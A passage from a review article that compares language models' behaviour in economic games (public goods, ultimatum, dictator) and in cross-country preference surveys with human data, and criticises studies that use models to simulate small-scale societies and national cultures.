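| Qwen 1.5 7B | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3 mini | 49% | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 55% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 20% | – | – |

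Eight of the eleven models with complete results began within 10 points of the human benchmark, but none finished near it. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell only in Qwen3-32B, which had contributed little to begin with. Contributions can decline under the game's rules. When Bin Tareaf replaced the models with a simple program that bases its contribution on what others give, contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

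The table also shows that a model's generosity in one game poorly predicts its generosity in another. Qwen3-8B, for example, made some of the lowest ultimatum offers but contributed everything to the pot.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found the same failure in six Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 32B, under 360 combinations of size, temperature, wording and other settings. It compared them with students in St. Gallen, one of the 16 cities. The students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose by 0.13 to 0.24 on average, depending on size. The models' contributions fell in only a few combinations, all using the 3B model with a competitive wording, and by at most 0.63 tokens per round.

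When asked directly how much it would contribute given the other players' average contribution, the 32B model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token of theirs, much as people do. In the full game, this did not lead to a decline in contributions. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the temperatures tested.

Other public goods tests are harder to compare with human data because their rules or instructions differ. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 carry their earnings over from round to round, so money contributed early can keep growing. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) states that everyone is better off when everyone contributes and tells the model to consider how its choice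 will affect later rounds, so high contributions are unsurprising.

### Adding punishment

The Qwen 2.5 study also added a punishment stage with the same prices as the 16-city experiment. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, punishment raised people's final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. Punishment slightly lowered contributions by Qwen 2.5 models of every size.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Final round without punishment | Final round with punishment | Change |
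|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Bin Tareaf's results are similar. Final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, by up to 53% of the endowment. They fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

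An increase of 12 tokens is a high benchmark, though. Punishment also slightly lowered students' contributions in Athens and Riyadh, so a small fall is within the range of human behavior. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen 2.5 models punished antisocially, giving more punishment to players who contributed more, while the 32B model punished low contributors instead.

The students often punished out of revenge, but the models don't seem to. How much a Qwen player was punished in one round had almost no relation to how much it punished in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models already targeted high contributors in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. The pattern also changed with the wording. The software counted unreadable answers as no punishment, so the models probably punished more than reported.

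This can make cultural tests misleading. If one of these models were asked to play a student from Athens, it could appear to reproduce the city's antisocial punishment when it was only behaving as it does without a persona. The researcher would have to check that it plays a student from Boston differently.

### Families and generations

Nearly all of these public goods results come from small models that run on a researcher's own computer. The broadest evidence for larger commercial models comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026), which tested 25 models on 38 games. Its cooperation rate combines ten of these games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, so it doesn't measure contributions alone. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single prisoner's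 dilemma and contribute about 38% of their money in public goods games.

The rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows several lines of models, each from older to newer.

| Line of models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 mini 38.5%, GPT-5 mini 6.3% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
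| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic, larger | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

The first two rows are the most reliable, because those models played hundreds of games against one another as well as against simple programs. The larger models played only against the programs, usually in fewer than 100 cooperation games each. A model that responds to its opponent will score differently against different opponents, so comparing rates within a row is safer than comparing them between rows.

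Affonso concludes that the developer best predicts how much a model cooperates. This fits Anthropic's larger models, which cooperate at nearly identical rates. Knowing the developer helps little with OpenAI's models, which range from 1.5% to 53.7%, or Google's, which range from 8.3% to 56.8%. Over about the same period, OpenAI's mini models became much less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became much more cooperative.

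Models with similar cooperation rates can behave very differently at the end of a game. People still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round of these games and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro clearly responds to the final round, unlike Qwen 2.5 32B, but its drop to zero is no closer to human behavior than not responding at all.

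The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given the earlier swings, it is unsafe to assume that their successors play the same way. A test of cultural role-play therefore needs its own baseline from the same model version, using the same prompt with only the persona removed.

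## Can a model play as a member of a small-scale society?

The main attempt so far is *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025), which had GPT-3.5 play the dictator and ultimatum games as a member of each of six small-scale societies. According to the counts in the paper's appendix, describing a society to the model changed its answers but mostly did not bring them close to what people there did. This is a weaker result than the paper's claim that its simulated players, called synthetic cultural agents, behave much like the real populations.

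Five of the societies (the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché and Orma) had played at least one of these games in the field. The sixth, the Yanomami of the Venezuelan and Brazilian Amazon, had not, so the agent's answers for them are predictions.

### From a web search to a player

González Bonorino and colleagues first had a model describe each society from memory, but they found these descriptions unreliable. They switched to retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt. For each society, their software took four steps:

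1. It ran a Google search asking what characterizes the tribe and downloaded the top results.
2. It cut the text into overlapping passages of 2,000 words and selected the ten most relevant.
3. It gave these passages to a more capable model, which wrote a cultural profile covering way of life, economy, kinship, politics and values.
4. It put the profile in GPT-3.5's system prompt, with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe.

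The search results for the Hadza included Wikipedia, a National Geographic encyclopedia entry, a radio network's article about gut bacteria and a blog post calling the Hadza way of life "depression-proof". It is not clear which model wrote the profiles. The published code uses GPT-4 and limits each profile to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. But in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, the revised version for a 2026 conference, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja report that Claude 3 Opus wrote better profiles than GPT-4o.

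The agents then answered yes-or-no questions about dividing $10, which the prompt described as a day's pay. For example, the researchers asked proposers whether they would offer $3 and responders whether they would accept $3. The offers ranged from $0 to $10 in $1 steps. The researchers asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,100 answers per society in each role. They report similar results when GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus played instead.

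They also ran GPT-3.5 without a profile, as a benchmark for WEIRD populations. In that prompt the other person was a "player" instead of a "tribe member", so the persona was not the only difference.

Each agent answered first and then explained its answer. The researchers use the explanations to check that the model understood the game. But a language model writes one word after another, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot have influenced it. Some explanations are also odd. For example, the Tsimané agent refused to offer $6 and then explained that it valued cooperation and community well-being.

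### Dictators who refuse nearly everything

In a dictator game, human dictators choose how much to give, but these agents had to accept or refuse a split that an experimenter proposed. They accepted only 178 of 6,600 proposals.

| Society | Agent agrees to give nothing (of 100) | Agent agrees to any other split (of 1,000) | What people gave in the first field round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 3 | 10 | not tested |
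| Orma | 11 | 24 | 31% on average, most often half |
| Tsimané | 21 | 25 | 32% on average, never nothing |
| Hadza | 7 | 29 | 20% on average, most often 10% |
| Machiguenga | 20 | 24 | not tested |
| Yanomami | 1 | 3 | not tested |

A dictator has to choose an amount to give, even if that amount is zero. An agent that accepted exactly one of the eleven splits each time would have said yes 100 times. The Tsimané agent said yes most often, and it did so 46 times, so we can't treat these answers as gifts or calculate an average gift from them.

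The prompt's wording may have caused this. It said the agent would give "at most" a certain sum, which left unclear whether the agent had to give that much. It also didn't say what would happen if the agent refused.

González Bonorino and colleagues focus on offers of zero, which the Machiguenga agent accepted 20 times and the Aché agent 3 times. They consider this difference realistic because the Machiguenga cooperate mainly within families, whereas the Aché share food widely. But neither society had played the dictator game in the field, so there were no field results to compare with the agents' behavior.

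The Tsimané and the Hadza had both played the game, and the agents got the order of the two societies wrong. The Tsimané agent agreed to give nothing three times as often as the Hadza agent (p = 0.007). In the first field round, every Tsimané player gave something, while Hadza players often gave nothing.

### Offers and refusals

The ultimatum game produced more usable answers, which the table compares with the first field round. Each agent's average offer counts every "yes" as one offer of that size. This conversion is rough, since an agent willing to offer 60% might prefer to offer 40% if it could choose.

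| Society | Average offer, people | Average offer, agent | Offers of 20% or less refused, people | Offers of 10% and 20% refused, agent | Even splits refused, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0 of 2 | 158 of 200 | 39 of 100 |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | none made | 154 of 200 | 46 of 100 |
| Tsimané | 37% | 56% | 0 of 5 | 149 of 200 | 41 of 100 |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 9 of 21 | 173 of 200 | 17 of 100 |
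| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 1 of 10 | 107 of 200 | 43 of 100 |
| Yanomami | not tested | 46% | not tested | 189 of 200 | 63 of 100 |

In the five societies with field data, the agents' average offers fall between 55% and 58%, while the real averages range from 26% to 48%. The level error is about 19 percentage points, the spread ratio between societies is 0.17, and the rank correlation is zero. Predicting 40% for every society would have been more accurate than the agents' averages in four of the five.

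The Machiguenga agent was the least accurate. It was willing to offer 60% of the money in 75 of 100 runs, more often than any other agent. The most common offer among real Machiguenga was 15%.

The researchers' summary of the field data gives 31% as the average ultimatum offer among the Orma, but the 2004 synthesis of the field project gives that figure as their average dictator gift. This discrepancy makes one comparison look different.

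The responders' answers are easier to compare with human data because people in the second field round also decided in advance which offers they would accept. Fewer than 15% of Tsimané in that round refused an offer of a tenth of the stake. The Tsimané agent refused the same offer in 86 of 100 runs.

The agents also turned down many good offers. People in several societies do refuse generous offers, but in the first field round, Aché players accepted all 51 offers and Tsimané players all 70. The agents playing as members of these two societies refused about 40% of even splits.

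The agents match the field data in one respect. Among the five societies with field data, the Hadza agent refused low offers most often, as did the real Hadza. This is the best support for the claim that the agents resemble people qualitatively, if not quantitatively, but it is limited. A random ordering of the five societies would put the Hadza first one time in five, and the Hadza agent's refusals of low offers did not differ significantly from those of the Aché or Orma agents.

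### Did recent markets make the agents stricter?

González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the agents refused more than people did. They say this may be a limitation of the method, but they also suggest that the agents may be more up to date than the field data. The profiles draw on recent web pages, and people in these societies may now trade more and live in larger communities, which might make them play more like people in industrialized countries.

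These five agents refused an even split in 17 to 46 of 100 runs. Some change since the fieldwork is plausible, but market integration can't explain these refusals, because people in industrialized countries, which are the most market-integrated, hardly ever refuse an even split.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 refused almost every offer up to and including half even without a profile. The profiles made it more likely to accept, which moved it toward human behavior, but not far enough. This effect of the method is real, and comparing the results with those of the unprompted model shows it better than comparing societies does.

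The researchers add that highly cooperative societies may accept low offers to preserve harmony. They therefore have one explanation for frequent refusals and another for rare ones, so almost any result would fit. A better test would be to give one agent a profile of the Tsimané based on descriptions written around 2000 and another agent a profile based on current descriptions, then check whether the second agent refuses more often.

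### What does a significant difference show?

The main statistical evidence comes from a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which checks whether the agents said yes at different rates after accounting for the size of the split. The test statistic was 27.5 for dictators, 60.8 for proposers and 27.7 for responders, all with p-values below 0.001. The reported p-values match a test with one degree of freedom, but a comparison of six groups has five, so it isn't clear exactly what the test compared. The counts differ enough that a standard comparison would probably be significant too.

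Such a result shows that the six prompts produce different answers. The test contains no human data, so it can't show whether any of the answers are accurate. An agent that swapped the Hadza and Aché answers would get the same statistic.

Among proposers, the test result also depends on how readily an agent answers yes, as well as on its generosity. The Machiguenga agent answered yes to 330 of its 1,100 possible offers and the Tsimané agent to 181. Their average offers were almost identical, so they differed mainly in how often they agreed.

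The p-values also depend on how often the researchers repeated the question, because with enough repeats even a tiny difference between two prompts becomes statistically significant. González Bonorino and colleagues state that the Hadza agent refused low offers significantly more often than the Tsimané agent, but their table gives a p-value of 0.205. The table averages the answers to offers of 10%, 20% and 30%, as if each agent had given 100 answers instead of 300. Using all 300 gives a p-value of about 0.03.

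In a human experiment, 100 answers from 100 people also show how much people differ. Here, all 100 answers come from one model with one profile, and the 2026 version acknowledges that the agents do not represent variation within a population. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new colleague, distinguishes repeating a question, which measures the model's tendencies more precisely, from testing more people, which measures the population more precisely.

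Running a single profile repeatedly also can't separate the effect of the society from the effect of how the profile describes it. Researchers could generate ten profiles of the Hadza from different web pages and ten of the Aché. If two Hadza agents differed as much as a Hadza agent and an Aché agent, the apparent cultural difference could be due to the wording of the profiles.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers check language models against people. In the largest such comparison it describes, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, which is a general reason to distrust significant results from simulations.

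The 2026 version lists three findings that the agents were meant to reproduce: people are not purely selfish, societies differ, and economic and social conditions shape behavior. The first two are very easy to satisfy. An agent that answered at random would not be purely selfish, and any prompts that affect the model will make the simulated societies differ. The third is a more meaningful test, and the agents fail it because their offers do not rank the societies in the same order as the real offers do.

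### Could the model have seen the results?

The field results for all five societies came out years before GPT-3.5 was trained, so the model may have learned them. The web search could also add them to the agent's profile. For example, a page about the Hadza might mention that they often reject low offers, and the profile could then include this.

The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue that a valid test requires data that were not in the model's training text. In the 2026 version, González Bonorino and colleagues accept that their study does not meet this standard, but they say that even "regurgitation" of published results is useful if it makes the agent more representative of the population.

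That reply works for some purposes. A researcher who wants to try out instructions on a simulated Hadza player may not care where the realism comes from. But the method's main attraction is simulating societies that nobody has studied, and the reply doesn't help there because there are no published results for a model to repeat.

González Bonorino gave another answer in an interview that the marketing firm Pedowitz Group summarizes in *Can AI actually represent human beings*. Reviewers had worried that the model was repeating a paper from its training data, so the team ran the model without the method, and the results were "completely off". This confirms that the profiles matter, but it can't show whether they convey a way of life or simply remind the model of a published result. To find out, the researchers could run the games again with any mention of experiments removed from the profiles,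 then again with the society's name removed.

The agents' mistakes suggest that memorization played only a small part. The model had the Tsimané refuse most low offers, which it would not have done if it were repeating the published results.

### The Yanomami prediction

The Yanomami agent refused most proposals in all three roles. As a dictator, it agreed to 4 of 1,100 splits. As a proposer, it agreed to 73 of 1,100 offers, compared with 181 to 330 for the other agents. As a responder, it refused 91% of offers between 10% and 30%, and it turned down the entire $10 in 62 of 100 runs.

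The Yanomami agent refused almost every division, whether or not it gained from it. As a dictator, it accepted giving nothing once in 100 runs, while a selfish player would accept every time. As a proposer, it agreed to offer 10% five times, though a selfish player would be glad to make that offer. These counts contradict González Bonorino and colleagues' description of the agent as the closest of the six to purely selfish play in both roles.

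In the 2026 version, the researchers speculate that exchange among the Yanomami creates lasting relationships and obligations, so people might refuse money to avoid unwanted ties. Fieldworkers in Papua New Guinea gave a similar explanation for refusals of large offers, but they were explaining what people had done. The researchers are explaining the output of a model that also refused most offers when it was given no profile, so its refusals may have nothing to do with the Yanomami.

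The prediction is at least testable. Most Yanomami responders should refuse low offers and equal splits, and the refusals should continue even when the offer is everything. If they accept nearly every offer, as the Tsimané and the Aché did in the first round, the agent's prediction was badly wrong. Hullman and colleagues argue that a partial match in one setting cannot rule out systematic errors in another, so the agents' one success with the Hadza is little reason to trust this prediction.

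González Bonorino and colleagues propose the right kind of test: build a profile of a society that has never played these games, record the agent's answers, and only then do the fieldwork. Published results from that society could not influence the agent, because none would exist yet. The test would need several societies, since a single match could be luck. The researchers would also have to publish exact predictions before the fieldwork and compare them with a simple guess, such as an average offer of 40%.

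### From tribes to countries

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with small-scale societies. The follow-up by Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues studies countries, using survey questions instead of games. Instead of giving the model a written profile, the researchers further trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 16 countries, using invented pairs of responses to 658 situations. If a country's trust score in the Global Preference Survey was zero or higher, they trained its version to prefer the more trusting response. Otherwise, they trained it to prefer the less trusting one. They did the same for the survey's other five traits.

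They then gave the trained models questions from the World Values Survey without naming the country. The models' trust scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the Global Preference Survey scores that the researchers had started from, but only 0.32 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.77) with the answers people in those countries gave to the same questions. The human answers correlated only 0.39 with the Global Preference Survey, also with a very wide interval, so the two surveys may not measure quite the same kind of trust.

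Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues conclude that a model can preserve the information researchers give it without reproducing how people respond. They propose a blinded trial in which the trained models and human experts each choose survey questions, and researchers then test both sets on people.

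## Can models predict how countries differ?

Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues trained a separate model on each country's survey scores. It would be much easier to name the country in the prompt and rely on what an ordinary model has already learned about it. Models prompted this way predict some differences between people in the same country, such as those between men and women, but they are much worse at predicting differences between countries.

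### Simulating a survey of 74 countries

The largest test, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, repeated the Global Preference Survey with language models in place of people. The researchers wrote persona prompts for about 70,000 of the survey's real respondents. Each prompt gave one person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated math skill, and told the model to make its own choice. Each simulated country therefore had the same mix of ages, genders and self-rated math skill as the real sample, and the researchers could compare each model answer with the real person's answer.

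The researchers gave the model the persona and the questions in the local language, mostly translated with Google Translate, with sums of money in the local currency. They kept only people who had answered in their country's most common survey language. This left about 90% of the original sample overall, but only about 30% in Rwanda and South Africa.

Each question was sent in a separate request, so the model's earlier answers could not influence later ones. This also means that only the persona connects a simulated person's answers. A real person who donates a lot may also be unusually trusting for reasons unrelated to age or gender, but separate requests can't reproduce that link.

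The audit counts eight models, but one of them is GPT-4o mini run a second time with everything in English:

- **August 2024**: GPT-4o mini
- **March 2025**: Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3
- **April and May 2025**: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini and the English version of GPT-4o mini
- **September and October 2025**: GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash

One of the two altruism questions asks how much of an unexpected sum the person would donate to a good cause. This resembles a dictator game, except that the money is hypothetical and the recipient is a cause instead of another player.

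### People in the same country

The first two columns of numbers below show how well the predictions matched individuals. A positive correlation within a country means that people with higher predicted scores tended to have higher measured scores. The slope is the average difference in measured score between two people in the same country whose predicted scores differ by one point. The last column shows the slope when the two people also have the same age, gender and math skill.

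| Preference | Within-country correlations above zero | Slope | Slope, same age, gender and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 98.7% | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Patience | 97.3% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Altruism | 92.5% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Negative reciprocity | 85.3% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Positive reciprocity | 83.3% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Trust | 50.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The correlations are nearly always positive for risk taking and patience, but the slopes are small. Except for risk taking, a predicted difference of one point corresponds to a difference of a tenth of a point or less in the survey. Nearly all of this relationship comes from age, gender and math skill, as expected, because the persona contains little else about the person.

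The models' clear failure is on trust, where positive correlations are about as common as negative ones. This may be because of how the models connect trust with ability. In the survey, people who rate their math skills higher trust others slightly more, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the English version of GPT-4o mini predicted the opposite. These four are also the only ones whose trust predictions correlated negatively in most countries. GPT-4o's correlation was positive in only 16 of 74 countries.

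The models also exaggerated some differences between men and women. Women score higher than men on altruism in the survey, and all eight sets of predictions overstated this difference, by 0.06 to 0.45 standard deviations. This may be partly because the predictions vary less than the survey scores. The researchers measured each gap relative to the spread of scores in its own data, so the same gap looks larger when scores vary less.

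For altruism, every model produced less than a fifth as many distinct scores as the people in the same country, and DeepSeek-V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same score. The survey fills in some missing answers with estimates, which adds distinct values to the human data. Trust is measured with a single question and has no such estimates, but on that question even the most varied model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used only about seven of the 11 possible answers in an average country.

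### How a model can be right about people and wrong about countries

Suppose we measure risk taking for one older and one younger person in each of three countries. All the scores here are invented.

| Country | Measured, older | Measured, younger | Measured average | Predicted, older | Predicted, younger | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
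| C | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The model correctly predicts that younger people take more risks, and it gets the size of the gap exactly right. Across the six people, the correlation between predicted and measured scores is 0.71. But the model ranks the countries in reverse order, so the rank correlation between countries is −1.

This happens because the age gap is four points and neighboring countries differ by only one. The real survey has the same imbalance, since around nine-tenths of the variation is between people in the same country. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, a paper on the human survey, reports that preferences vary systematically with age, gender and cognitive ability. A model that has learned these patterns can appear accurate across 70,000 people while predicting almost nothing about how Japan differs from Brazil.

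### Comparing countries

The audit tested the predicted differences between countries in two ways. First, it split the countries into a high and a low half on each of 15 cultural scales, including Hofstede's individualism and power distance, and compared the preferences of the two halves. A prediction matched the survey if both showed a significant gap in the same direction or neither showed a significant gap. The audit did the same for gender, age and math skill.

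Second, they checked whether the predictions reproduced 35 published findings about countries, such as the finding that richer countries are more patient. They counted a finding as reproduced if the correlation was in the right direction and significant at the 10% level. Two of the findings aren't in the table because they concern how much men and women differ in each country.

| Preference | Gender, age and skill gaps matched | Cultural gaps matched | Findings about countries reproduced |
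|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 96% | 68% | 28% |
| Patience | 100% | 58% | 16% |
| Altruism | 71% | 61% | 42% |
| Negative reciprocity | 92% | 30% | 3% |
| Positive reciprocity | 38% | 33% | 13% |
| Trust | 67% | 48% | 14% |

Overall, the models matched 77% of the gaps by gender, age and skill, but only 50% of the cultural gaps. If we ignore statistical significance and look only at direction, they got 58% of the cultural gaps right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

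The contrast is clearest for negative reciprocity, the willingness to take revenge or punish. The models could predict which people within a country report being more willing to do so, but were very poor at predicting which countries have more of these people. This suggests that they would also predict differences in punishment between countries poorly, although even people's own survey answers only weakly predict how they punish in games played for real money.

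GPT-4o reproduced the most findings about countries, 13 of 35, while the local-language version of GPT-4o mini reproduced one. Together, the eight sets of predictions reproduced 53 of 280. Predictions unrelated to the survey would succeed about 14 times by chance, so the models' predictions contained some information about how countries differ. But in another 28 cases, the predictions showed a significant relationship in the wrong direction, about twice as many as expected by chance.

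Across countries, for example, the correlation between patience and income per head is 0.63 among people, 0.29 in GPT-4o's predictions and −0.29 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore wrongly predicted that people in poorer countries tend to be more patient. GPT-4o made a similar mistake about trust. Trust tends to be higher in countries farther from the equator (a correlation of 0.28), but GPT-4o predicted that it would be lower there (−0.52).

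Altruism has the best score in the last column, mostly because six of the eight sets of predictions reproduced the finding that countries with stronger family ties are slightly more altruistic. The actual correlation is 0.27, and all six overstated it, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.57.

The models' national averages are consistent but often wrong. Unreliable human data doesn't explain these errors, although it could partly explain a poor result for small-scale societies. The researchers repeatedly split each country's respondents into two random halves and estimated the reliability of the national averages at 0.98 in the survey and 0.99 in the predictions.

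We also can't treat agreement between models as a sign that they are right. The gaps they predicted between groups of people had an average correlation of 0.82 across models, even when the predictions differed from the survey. For cultural gaps, the average was only 0.30, so changing the model can change which countries appear more patient or more trusting.

Predictions matched individuals slightly better in richer countries with better digital infrastructure. In the audit's regressions, the within-country correlation was only about 0.02 higher in a country with ten times the income per head. The number of people or internet users in a country made no clear difference to the correlation.

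The researchers conclude that simulated respondents can help with early hypotheses and with checking a study's design, but can't replace representative surveys. This seems right for comparisons between countries, at least for these models. None of them was the strongest model on the market by late 2026, and GPT-4o did better than most of the smaller ones, so newer models need separate tests.

### Forecasting dictator games

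The audit used role-play, but Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, asked for forecasts and tested these against actual dictator game experiments. They collected 108 sets of instructions from 38 articles, covering 12 countries by their count. They gave each set to GPT-4 and asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the country where the experiment took place and estimate how many would make each choice.

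In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average and GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. Its prediction was too high in 74 of the games. The gap between the averages, about 12 percentage points, is large for this game, because many experiments differ from each other by less than that.

GPT-4 did get the general shape of the distribution right. People's gifts have three peaks, at nothing, half and everything, and so did the forecasts. The sizes of the peaks were wrong, as the 41 experiments with a full distribution show:

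| Gift | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

A forecast like this is much better than giving $50 in every run, as GPT-4o did when Wang and colleagues asked for its own choice, because it can include the people who keep everything, even if it has too few of them. Some of the error may come from how Capraro and colleagues recorded the forecasts. When GPT-4 gave one number for a range of gifts, they spread it evenly over the range in steps of 10%, which can flatten a peak. But their results were similar without the 11 cases that were hardest to convert.

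The forecasts also changed with the rules of the game. When dictators could take money from the recipient as well as give it, GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give anything. However, it still predicted an average gift of 17.6%, but people actually took an average of 16.7%.

GPT-4 was less successful at predicting the difference between real and imaginary money. In one German study, people gave 34% when the money was imaginary and 31% when it was real. In another version of the game from the same study, the figures were 45% and 35%. GPT-4 predicted the reverse both times, with gifts 10 points higher when the money was real. These are single forecasts, so the errors may be due to chance, but someone who wants to use survey answers to predict paid games needs a model that gets this difference right.

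### Did the country's name help?

In a regression, GPT-4's forecasts were no more accurate for English-speaking countries than for the rest. Capraro and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the experiments from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and found the same pattern. The forecasts were therefore too optimistic for Americans as well, and more information about countries where people don't speak English would not fix the problem.

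This check covers only the size of the error. We can roughly estimate the order of the countries from the list of experiments in the 2024 paper. The table shows simple averages for the six countries with at least three standard games.

| Country | Games | People gave | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Australia | 4 | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| United States | 49 | 31.5% | 44.7% |
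| Germany | 20 | 29.4% | 42.0% |
| Spain | 3 | 25.2% | 43.3% |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 22.8% | 43.6% |

GPT-4 correctly ranked Finland first, but the rank correlation is only 0.2. It would double if Australia and the United States, which are almost tied, swapped ranks. Predicting 30% for every country would have been more accurate than GPT-4 in five of the six countries.

These averages are weak evidence about countries, because the games' instructions also differ from country to country. All the Finnish games come from one study, and so do the Spanish ones. Within the United States alone, GPT-4's forecasts ranged from 17.5% to 80%, depending on the instructions. A proper test would keep the instructions the same and change only the country's name, then compare the forecasts with experiments that gave people in those countries the same instructions.

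The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), has 106 sets of instructions and adds GPT-4o. Like GPT-4, GPT-4o predicted the three main types of behavior but overestimated altruism and underestimated self-interest. The older chatbots Bard and Bing did not predict the types correctly. The benchmark is public, so researchers can run newer models on it, but those models may have been trained on the answers.

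### Does the prompt's language matter?

Translating the prompt is a popular way to get a model's answers to reflect a particular culture, on the theory that a model answering in Japanese draws more on what Japanese people have written. Language alone can't be enough, because a Spanish prompt could refer to someone in Bolivia or Spain.

In the audit, GPT-4o mini ran once in local languages and once in English with the same countries named. It predicted differences between countries worse in local languages, reproducing one of the 35 findings about countries, compared with seven in English. Local languages did better on trust within countries, where 84% of the correlations were positive, compared with 36% in English.

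Neither difference is entirely due to language. The two runs were more than eight months apart, and the first had a programming error. When the model rated itself 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, the software treated the answer as missing and repeated the question until the model gave another number. The local-language data therefore contain no zeros on these questions.

Other studies confirm that language changes a model's answers. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave the same psychological tests in Chinese and English to GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, asking each question 100 times in each language. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both models put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese, and more on the individual in English. An English prompt that described an average person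 born and living in China had a similar effect, so naming the country could largely replace translating the prompt for this purpose.

These tests measure attitudes and styles of reasoning rather than how people divide money. Language has less consistent effects in games. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models play the ultimatum game with each other in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. With one version of the prompt, the second player's earnings differed significantly between Gujarati and both English and Hindi. The first player's earnings did not differ significantly between any two languages.

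*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested versions of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT in a ten-round public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% in both languages, then usually fell faster and ended lower in Vietnamese. The paper suggests that models react more pessimistically to early free riding in Vietnamese. Another possible explanation is that models follow instructions less reliably in a language that appears less often in their training data.

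Translating a prompt can also change its meaning. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found large differences between languages in how much paired models cooperated and how strongly they reacted when all the payoffs grew or shrank. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the players' objective differently from the others, so the paper treats these differences as effects of the particular prompts, not as evidence about culture. The same caution applies to any study with one translation per language. Several independent translations into each language would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

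Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. If a model gives less in Vietnamese than in English, the difference is accurate only if people in Vietnam also give less. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's moral judgments in several languages with answers from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's judgments changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the measured differences between countries. Its answers were closest to those of people in WEIRD countries.

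### Punishment in the sixteen cities

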